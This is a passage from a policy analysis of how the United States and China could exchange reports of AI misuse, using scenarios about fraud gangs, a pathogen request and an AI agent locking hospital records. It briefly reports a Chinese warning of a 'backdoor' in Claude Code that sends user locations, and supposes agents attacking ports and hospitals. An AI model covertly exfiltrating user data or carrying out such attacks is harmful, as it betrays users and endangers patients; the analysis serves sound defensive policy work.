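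China also accuses the United States of planting false trails. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Spokesperson’s Remarks on Report Revealing Truths of US Hyping up* (2024), Mao Ning said the United States had inserted text in Chinese and other languages to mislead investigators. China Daily's *Look who spies and puts the blame on others* (2024) identifies the tool as Marble. WikiLeaks published Marble's code in 2017 and said it came from the CIA. The code can disguise text inside a program and includes examples in Chinese and Russian. It shows that American spies thought about hiding their work, but not that they wrote Volt Typhoon's malware.

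The newest Chinese accusation came on 8 July 2026, when a vulnerability database run by China's industry ministry warned of a "backdoor" in Claude Code, a programming tool made by the American company Anthropic. According to Reuters, the warning was that some versions could send users' locations and identifying details to remote servers without their consent. Anthropic replied that the code was an experiment to prevent abuse, according to McCann (2026) in *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute*. Xiao reports that Alibaba banned the tool internally.

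Both descriptions could be accurate. A program that reports where users are would help a company find resellers and copiers in China, and the users have good reason to object to it. If Anthropic caught a fraud gang this way and American officials explained how, they would give Beijing more evidence for its complaint.

### Who gains from each label?

A sender often gains from calling a case state-backed. The label attracts attention and can justify sanctions or a larger budget, as the Chinese centre alleged. It is also less embarrassing for a victim to lose to a foreign intelligence service than to students. A recipient may therefore distrust the label even when it is accurate.

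The recipient has the opposite incentive, because calling the case private crime lets it deny responsibility and even offer to help. The Chinese claim that Volt Typhoon was a ransomware gang called Dark Power served this purpose. If Beijing believed it, a joint hunt for the gang would have been a sensible next step, but neither government is known to have proposed one. Asking for specific help tests a criminal explanation better than arguing about who is lying.

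However, admitting that a criminal group exists also exposes a government to criticism. If Chinese police say they have watched a gang in Fujian for two years, the FBI will ask why they did not arrest anyone. American police would face the same question about a gang in Florida. It is often safest for an official to protect his government by saying he has no information, though this answer is useless to the investigator.

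As in terrorism cases, it helps to describe what happened without labelling those responsible. A police officer can act more easily on "these accounts used this method against these victims" than on "your contractor did this". The officer may still conclude that his government's contractor was responsible, but he doesn't have to accept that in writing before he starts work.

### What does a state have to do once it knows?

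Knowing about a danger can also make a state legally responsible for the harm it causes. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice did not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. The court said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

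Governments disagree about whether this creates a binding duty to stop harmful activity online. France, Germany and Japan have said it does. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to call it a general legal obligation. China has used similar language in its statements on sovereignty in cyberspace, but that does not settle how much a government must do or how certain it must be before acting.

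Under the usual legal test, a state is responsible for what private people do if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice applied a strict version of this test in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. It found that the United States had broken the law by arming and training the contra rebels, but did not hold it responsible for the rebels' own abuses, because the United States had not controlled the operations in which they were committed.

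By this standard, a ministry is probably responsible for a particular break-in it orders from a contractor, but probably not for fraud by a gang it merely ignores. Ignoring the gang may still breach the ministry's own duty to act, if it has one. Officials might therefore prefer not to receive a report, because after reading it they could no longer say they didn't know.

The two countries have already accepted language that could help. In 2015 a United Nations group that included American and Chinese experts agreed on a voluntary rule that states should not knowingly allow wrongful cyber activity from their territory. In 2021 a second group, also with experts from both countries, explained how states should handle a warning about such activity. The receiving state should acknowledge the warning and make a reasonable effort to help, but acknowledging it does not mean agreeing with its contents.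 The warning also does not by itself imply that the receiving state is responsible. Every misuse report could include a standard note to this effect.

### Can they share information without agreeing on a culprit?

Supporters of an exchange can answer the objection about blame in several ways, and the answers cover different kinds of misuse.

| Kind of misuse | Is it often based in a third country? | Can defenders act without a culprit? | Would early contact prevent a crisis? |
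|---|---|---|---|
| Investment or romance fraud | Yes | Partly, by warning victims and blocking payments | Rarely needed |
| Data theft and extortion | Often | Yes | Sometimes |
| Attack on a port or power grid | Unclear at first | Yes | Yes, if the other side can supply evidence |
| Espionage by a contractor | The network may be, but not the employer | Partly | Seldom |
| Terrorist plot | Sometimes | Only partly, because police must find the person | Possibly |

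Many cases arise in countries neither government controls. Of the six hacking groups that Anthropic's September report describes at length, only one appears to be in China, and Anthropic identifies none as American. The others include Russian and French speakers. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so the count is weak evidence about hacking in general, but it shows that a report can be useful without accusing either government.

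In June 2026 the US Justice Department seized a cloud account belonging to subsidiaries of the Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, according to the IRS's *Justice Department seizes backend infrastructure used by the Huione group* (2026). The department alleges that the subsidiaries helped scammers move stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary banks. Investigators in both countries could use records from such an account without first settling whether any official had protected the company.

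The United States and China can still quarrel over an incident that involves a third country. When the United States and Paraguay said in July that they had found China-linked hackers in Paraguayan government systems, Lin Jian called it disinformation and urged other countries not to become American tools, according to China Military's *China firmly opposes U.S. using "cybersecurity" to smear China* (2026). In that case Paraguay was the victim and the alleged attacker was Chinese. A gang based in Cambodia may also have Chinese bosses, which again raises the question of who protects them.

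Defenders can often act without knowing who is responsible. If the Hunan group finds a flaw in a firewall, the manufacturer can fix it whether the students work for themselves or for a ministry. The sender should tell the manufacturer first, because the recipient's hackers could use the flaw until a fix is ready. The sender's hackers could use it too, which gives some agencies a reason not to report it. Descriptions of behaviour will usually stay useful for longer than file signatures, since the suspected Russian group's agents replaced their malware whenever security software recognised it.

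This covers a good deal of hacking. It is less useful against fraud, because a bank that recognises a scam may protect some customers while the gang moves on to other victims, and it does little to stop a person who already has a weapon and a plan. In these cases somebody eventually has to identify a suspect, and the two governments may again disagree about who he works for.

Early contact could help most when false evidence implicates one country in an attack on the other. This has happened between other countries. In February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Part of its code matched the work of North Korean hackers, but researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that someone had copied that part to mislead investigators. In 2020, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

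Suppose an AI agent shuts down the cranes at a port in Shanghai, and Chinese investigators trace the agent to an API key belonging to a company in Ohio. They could reasonably suspect the United States. American officials could ask the company and the AI developer for records, and might show that a thief had been using the key from a third country for two weeks. Xiao warns that an AI malfunction could also look like a deliberate attack, and proposes that agencies in both countries name emergency contacts.

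An American denial would not be enough, since a guilty government would also deny involvement. The United States would have to send evidence that Chinese investigators could check, such as connection times that match their own logs. The investigators would also have to believe that nobody had altered the records, which would be easier if some of the evidence came from a company in a third country.

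Early contact helps much less when the evidence correctly points to the other country's nationals or proxies. In the Volt Typhoon case, the reported private meeting was more informative than the public denials, but it took place about 19 months after Microsoft had named the group. If the account is right, the Americans there heard a warning about Taiwan.

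## Which channel could carry the reports?

The United States and China could send each other reports of AI misuse in four ways. Officials could use the incident channel once it is working. The FBI and China's Ministry of Public Security could contact each other directly. The two countries' cyber emergency teams, which help organisations under attack, could exchange technical details. Either government could also go through a third party, such as INTERPOL or the country where a gang is based.

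| Route | Who speaks to whom | Likely speed | Legal effect | When relations sour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Undecided | Hours, if somebody answers | None | Untested, but older hotlines have gone unanswered |
| Police liaison | FBI and Ministry of Public Security | Days for a lead, months for an arrest | Police can open a case, but courts usually need formal evidence | China suspended it in 2022 |
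| Cyber emergency teams | CISA in the United States, CNCERT/CC in China | Hours to days | None, since they advise and warn | Probably continues, with little trust |
| INTERPOL or a third country | Police forces, through INTERPOL or the host | Hours to stop a payment, months for a raid | Depends on the law where police act | Most likely to survive |

### Does the incident channel suit misuse?

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the channel for AI incidents that could threaten national security. A scam that takes one retiree's pension does not, so an official could reject nearly every fraud report on that ground. This would be true even if the scam industry as a whole is a national threat, because the channel would carry reports of single cases.

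The channel is more likely to carry reports of more dangerous crimes. In early October Bessent said that the September talks had covered non-state actors who use AI for cyber or biological threats (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). So non-state actors were still on the American agenda that month, even though the summit texts leave them out. A plot involving a pathogen would clearly fit that agenda, and an attack on a hospital probably would.

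*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, proposes a channel that explicitly covers misuse by non-state actors. But the paper defines an AI incident as an event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response, which again leaves out the fraud gang. This narrow definition is sensible for an emergency line, because an officer who receives 40 fraud reports a day may miss an urgent report about a hospital.

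*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no working criteria for when a country should take an AI incident to other countries, so officials will have to set their own.

The two governments have had a hotline between their capitals since 1998 and a defence line since 2008. Karson and Koh note that calls on the older line went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. Calls on the defence line require 48 hours' notice. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, gives a more hopeful example from 2020, when General Mark Milley reportedly used the defence line to assure his Chinese counterpart that no American attack was coming.

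These lines connect leaders and generals, who have to worry about what an answer commits them to. A misuse report rarely needs anyone so senior, and a duty officer who can get a bank account frozen would be more useful.

### Expertise and authority

Whoever receives a report must understand it and be able to act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that hardly any agency in either country can do both, and traces this problem, Xiao's "expertise-authority gap," through the two governments.

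In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, knows the most about testing frontier models, but it cannot make a company do anything. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. The Treasury leads the talks with China, but it has few staff working on them and little experience with AI.

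The Chinese Foreign Ministry represents China abroad, but it lacks technical staff and does not have the rank to direct the police or the internet regulator. China's nearest equivalent to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutions. Several of them test models, but the network itself does not.

Asia Society blames this gap for the end of the Geneva dialogue, which generalist diplomats and White House staff ran and which did not continue under the next president. This may overstate the gap's role, since new administrations often drop their predecessors' talks regardless of who staffed them. But the incident channel carries the same risk, because two presidents can set it up without anyone at either end being able to act on the reports.

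The gap matters much less for fraud than for other misuse. A police officer needs a contact at a bank or cryptocurrency exchange to act on a gang's wallet address, but doesn't need to know how to test a model. In a pathogen case, somebody has to judge whether the model's answers were dangerous, and few diplomats or police officers could. The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, but not biological ones, in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

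Karson and Koh suggest one way to close the gap. The State Department would run the American end with CAISI's help, and the Foreign Ministry would run the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This would bring diplomats and technical specialists together but leave out the police, so someone would still have to forward to them any report that called for an arrest.

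### Police and cyber emergency teams

Police in both countries have the authority and some of the expertise. The FBI's December warning about AI attack frameworks was detailed enough for defenders to use, and China's Ministry of Public Security has a cybersecurity bureau that, according to Asia Society, is paying more attention to weaknesses in AI systems. Both forces mainly lack quick access to people who can explain how a criminal used a particular model, and many of those people work for AI companies.

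Companies could therefore supply some of the reports. Before the September talks, the United States suggested that American and Chinese laboratories should "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already has a mandate to set up channels for sharing information about flaws in models, threats to them and worrying capabilities. But a laboratory cannot freeze a bank account or search a flat, so its report would still have to go through one of the four routes to somebody who can.

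Cyber emergency teams are better placed to deal with hacking. CISA, the American cyber defence agency, and CNCERT/CC, the Chinese national team, can both tell an organisation that attackers are inside its network and explain how to get them out, even without knowing who the attackers are. CNCERT/CC also has some knowledge of AI misuse because it helped write China's AI Safety Governance Framework. The 2025 version of the framework grades AI risks and covers cyberattacks and weapons.

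Each team has also taken part in its government's accusations. CISA has repeatedly published warnings about Chinese state hackers, and in December 2024 CNCERT/CC accused American intelligence of breaking into two Chinese technology organisations. Before sharing a list of compromised machines, an engineer at either agency would need to be sure that it would not reach the other country's hackers. Against fraud, the teams can do little beyond getting websites blocked.

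### INTERPOL and third countries

INTERPOL has 196 member countries, each with a national bureau that can send messages over a secure network to the countries it chooses. The American bureau is part of the Justice Department and the Chinese one belongs to the Ministry of Public Security, so messages sent this way often reach the same officials as direct police contact would. The advantages of using INTERPOL are that police in a third country can receive the same message and that neither government has to admit to a special relationship with the other. Both countries stayed in INTERPOL after China suspended bilateral police cooperation in 2022.

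INTERPOL's best-known tool is the red notice, which asks police worldwide to find and provisionally arrest a person. INTERPOL's constitution forbids it to take part in political, military, religious or racial matters, but governments have repeatedly obtained notices against their opponents. China obtained one against Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist and German citizen who later led the World Uyghur Congress, and INTERPOL didn't delete it until 2018. In July 2021 Morocco arrested Idris Hasan, another Uyghur, on a notice requested by China. INTERPOL cancelled the notice the next month, but Morocco held him until 2025.

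Russia does this as well as China, and has tried many times to use INTERPOL against the financier Bill Browder. The practice is a good reason to send a misuse report as a restricted message about a payment or a website, and to avoid a notice about a person unless the evidence of a crime is strong.

A third country can do things that INTERPOL cannot, such as raid a building, as Dubai did. But it also has its own interests, as the Americans found in Madagascar. China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization looks like another possible go-between, but none of its 29 countries is a major Western democracy (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

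### A fraud gang in a third country

The gang that robs retirees in Ohio and Guangdong would be a case for the police. An exchange might go like this:

1. A woman in Ohio complains to the FBI. Her screenshots show the gang's website and the wallet address she paid.
2. The FBI sends both to the Ministry of Public Security the same day and asks whether anyone in China has paid the same wallet.
3. Police in Guangdong find 30 complaints that mention the website. They send back the bank accounts those victims paid.
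4. The FBI obtains the gang's account records from the American AI company with a subpoena, and the conversations with a judge's warrant. The conversations show that the gang is still courting six other people in Guangdong.
5. The FBI sends those six phone numbers and the dates of the next payments. Chinese police ring them.
6. Both forces send what they know about the gang's location to the police of the third country, through INTERPOL, and agree in advance who gets copies of the phones.

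The first exchange does not depend on the AI company, so it need not wait for the subpoena and warrant. Those may take a week or more, and the gang may have moved the money by then.

The FBI would withhold the full conversations, the names of American victims and the company's methods for linking accounts. The Chinese police would withhold most of their victims' bank records. Nobody could send records from the Chinese model, because the gang runs its own copy.

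A useful reply would contain something new, such as a frozen account, another wallet or the name of a recruiter. The exchange could fail if the ministry takes weeks to pass the website to Guangdong, or if the third country's police warn the gang or deport the suspects before anyone questions them. The incident channel would add very little, though a senior official might use it to ask why nobody was answering.

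### A request about a pathogen

Suppose a man in Chengdu asks an American model for help growing a dangerous virus, using a reseller that hides his location. The model refuses most of his requests and answers a few. He doesn't say why he wants the virus.

The company closes his account and tells the FBI, relying on the legal exception for threats to life. Government biologists conclude that the answers would help somebody with laboratory training. American officials then send a warning through the incident channel. It states the general type of pathogen, the city, how far the user got and how confident the officials are that he is dangerous. It leaves out his name, his prompts, the model's answers and how the company found him behind the reseller.

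Without the man's name, Chinese officials cannot arrest him, but they can check whether an approved laboratory in Chengdu is doing this kind of work and whether anybody there has reported missing samples or odd orders. The most useful thing they could report back is whether the work is licensed and accounted for. If nobody can account for it and the conversations show a plan to hurt people, American officials outside the police could review the evidence and approve sending the man's name to the Ministry of Public Security.

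This exchange would be most likely to fail if the man worked for a state laboratory. Officials might say the work was licensed, whether or not it was, or accuse an American company of spying on Chinese science. The delay could also be dangerous, because a user who has lost his account can switch to an open model that nobody monitors.

Now suppose a student in Boston asks a Chinese company's online model the same questions. The company would need official approval before it gave the FBI anything, so the warning would probably come from the Ministry of Public Security. The FBI could investigate, but it would need a warrant to search the student's home, and privacy law might prevent it from telling Beijing what it found. It might be able to reply only that it had received the warning and was checking. A Chinese official could take this as a refusal to cooperate, so the two sides would need to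 explain such limits to each other before the first case.

Asia Society thinks that biological, radiological and nuclear dangers may be an easier starting point for technical talks than cyberattacks, where both sides have more to hide. That seems right for talks about testing models, but the case of the man in Chengdu shows why exchanging reports on real people is harder.

### A break-in at a hospital

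In the last case, an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computer network at night and locks its patient records, forcing ambulances to go elsewhere. Investigators trace the agent's commands to a rented server in the other country. The technical request is the same whichever country the hospital is in.

| | Hospital in Cleveland, server in Hangzhou | Hospital in Chengdu, server in Virginia |
|---|---|---|
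| Who sends the details | CISA to CNCERT/CC, and the FBI to the Ministry of Public Security | The same agencies in the other direction |
| What they send | The server's address, the times of the attack, file signatures, and a request to disconnect the server and keep its logs | The same |
| What they withhold | Patient records, unrepaired flaws, and intelligence about who did it | The same, plus any data the Chinese authorities have not cleared |
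| A useful first reply | The server is off, the logs are safe, and police are identifying the customer | The same |
| The likeliest failure | The customer is a Chinese state contractor, and the logs disappear | American officials first spend days checking whether an American agency or contractor did it |

The incident channel would be useful here for a brief message between officials saying that patients are in danger, the technical teams have the details, and the sender is not accusing the recipient's government. The emergency teams could then work on the server while the police looked for the customer.

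The replies would differ because the two countries have different legal systems. The FBI can require an American hosting company to preserve its records for 90 days while prosecutors seek a court order. The FBI can then quickly tell Chengdu that the logs are safe, but it cannot hand them over at once. Chinese police could probably get the logs from Hangzhou faster, but the Americans would find it harder to check that they were complete. Each side could easily mistake the other's normal procedure for a cover-up.

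American officials who want the Hangzhou server disconnected within four hours would have to disconnect a server in Virginia just as quickly to protect a hospital in Chengdu. They might refuse if they thought the hospital served the Chinese army, or if they suspected that China was trying to find out whether an American agency had used the Virginia server. If they would refuse such a request, they should not expect China to do much about theirs.

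At first, neither side might know which model the agent was using. That is a problem if each government warns the other only about incidents involving its own models, as Bessent has suggested. In an emergency, officials should be able to send the warning first and identify the model later.

### Rules for an exchange

Reports should leave out any judgement about whom the culprit works for. Karson and Koh would exclude all attribution and intelligence from their channel. However, leaving out whom hackers work for can help a government that shelters them, because nobody confronts it. Police sometimes need a suspect's name, so their form could include a space for the name without asking for a sponsor.

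Starting with gangs in third countries would spare both governments some embarrassment. But it would exclude gangs in the recipient's own country, where the recipient could help most because its police could act directly. The sender might also get a gang's location wrong. The two sides could share only cases from third countries for a year and then add cases on their own territory.

A standard form, with the same fields in both languages, would save time. Karson and Koh suggest drawing on existing schemes, including the OECD's framework for reporting AI incidents. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that agreed categories of incident and named contacts would help officials establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. However, new kinds of attack may not fit any of the form's fields. Officials could add a space for comments, but they would be tempted to fill it with accusations.

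A written limit on use might allow the recipient to use a report only to investigate the crime, warn victims and protect computers. It should rule out using reports to train models or to pursue people for their political or religious views. Cyber emergency teams already mark documents with colours that show how widely they may be shared. But nobody can enforce these limits against a foreign government. American prosecutors also cannot promise complete secrecy, because they may have to show evidence to a defendant's lawyers.

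The recipient should acknowledge each report within a set time. Four hours would be reasonable when lives are at risk, and two working days for fraud. Meeting the four-hour limit would require paying for night staff who can read both languages. The acknowledgement should include a case number and the name of an officer, so that an automatic reply would not be enough.

Protecting the exchange from suspension is harder. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are especially sensitive to political quarrels, but the police cooperation that China suspended in 2022 was also civilian. The two governments could agree to keep answering reports about patients in danger or victims about to pay, whatever else they suspend. Each would give up some leverage, and leaders could break the promise in a serious crisis, so the governments should also agree in advance to send urgent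 reports through INTERPOL if the direct route closes. They may need this fallback soon, since CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal as threats to the current calm.

Regular use would also help, and Karson and Koh want routine exchanges in quiet periods so that the channel works in an emergency. Fraud cases could provide plenty of practice, but if all the reports go through the police, only the police will get it. If the incident channel's staff used the same form and received a monthly summary of the fraud cases, they would at least know the procedure and the people when a more dangerous case came up.

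### How could a sender tell whether anyone uses the reports?

A government that acts on a report can also keep it as intelligence. The FBI is part of the American intelligence community, and China's Ministry of Public Security pursues dissidents as well as fraudsters, so each side should assume that the other will keep everything it receives. The sender can often see whether anybody has acted on a report, but usually not how the other government uses it internally.

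Some results are visible from outside. A website goes offline, a wallet stops receiving money from Chinese victims, or a man who was about to pay tells the scammers that the police have called him. The AI company might see that message if it had left the scammers' account open for investigators. These signs can be misleading, because scammers often abandon websites anyway.

A comparison could show whether anyone acts on the reports. Suppose the FBI has found 120 scam websites hosted by Chinese companies, none with known current victims. It reports 60 of them, chosen at random, now and the rest a week later. If 24 of the unreported sites and 42 of the reported ones disappear during that week, somebody in China is very probably acting on the list. If only 27 of the reported sites disappear, the difference of three could easily be chance. China could run the same test on the United States.

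The recipient's questions can also help show how the report is being used. An investigator who is using it will ask about victims, payments and dates. If she asks only how the company spotted the accounts, the sender should worry, though a Chinese court might have a legitimate reason to ask that too. The sender should also watch whether the gang changes its methods days after each report, which would suggest a leak. The sender could trace a leak by giving different true details to different recipients. It should never plant false ones, since they could mislead a court or put an innocent person under suspicion.

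Silence is harder to interpret, because police have good reasons to keep investigations secret, sometimes for months. A recipient could reply that it is using the report and will say more by a certain date. Godek and Elmgren propose consultations after incidents, and the two countries could hold similar ones every six months to review reports still unanswered after their promised dates.

The earlier rule for deciding whether to share also suggests when to share less. In the fraud example, a sender that gets nothing in return gains from sharing only if the recipient acts on more than one report in five. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Chinese police had visibly acted on only 2 of the first 30 reports by the dates they had set, and had sent none of their own. The United States should then stop sending anything that reveals how its companies detect misuse. It could still send wallet addresses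 and the phone numbers of people about to be robbed, because sharing these does it much less harm and even a rare response might save somebody's pension.
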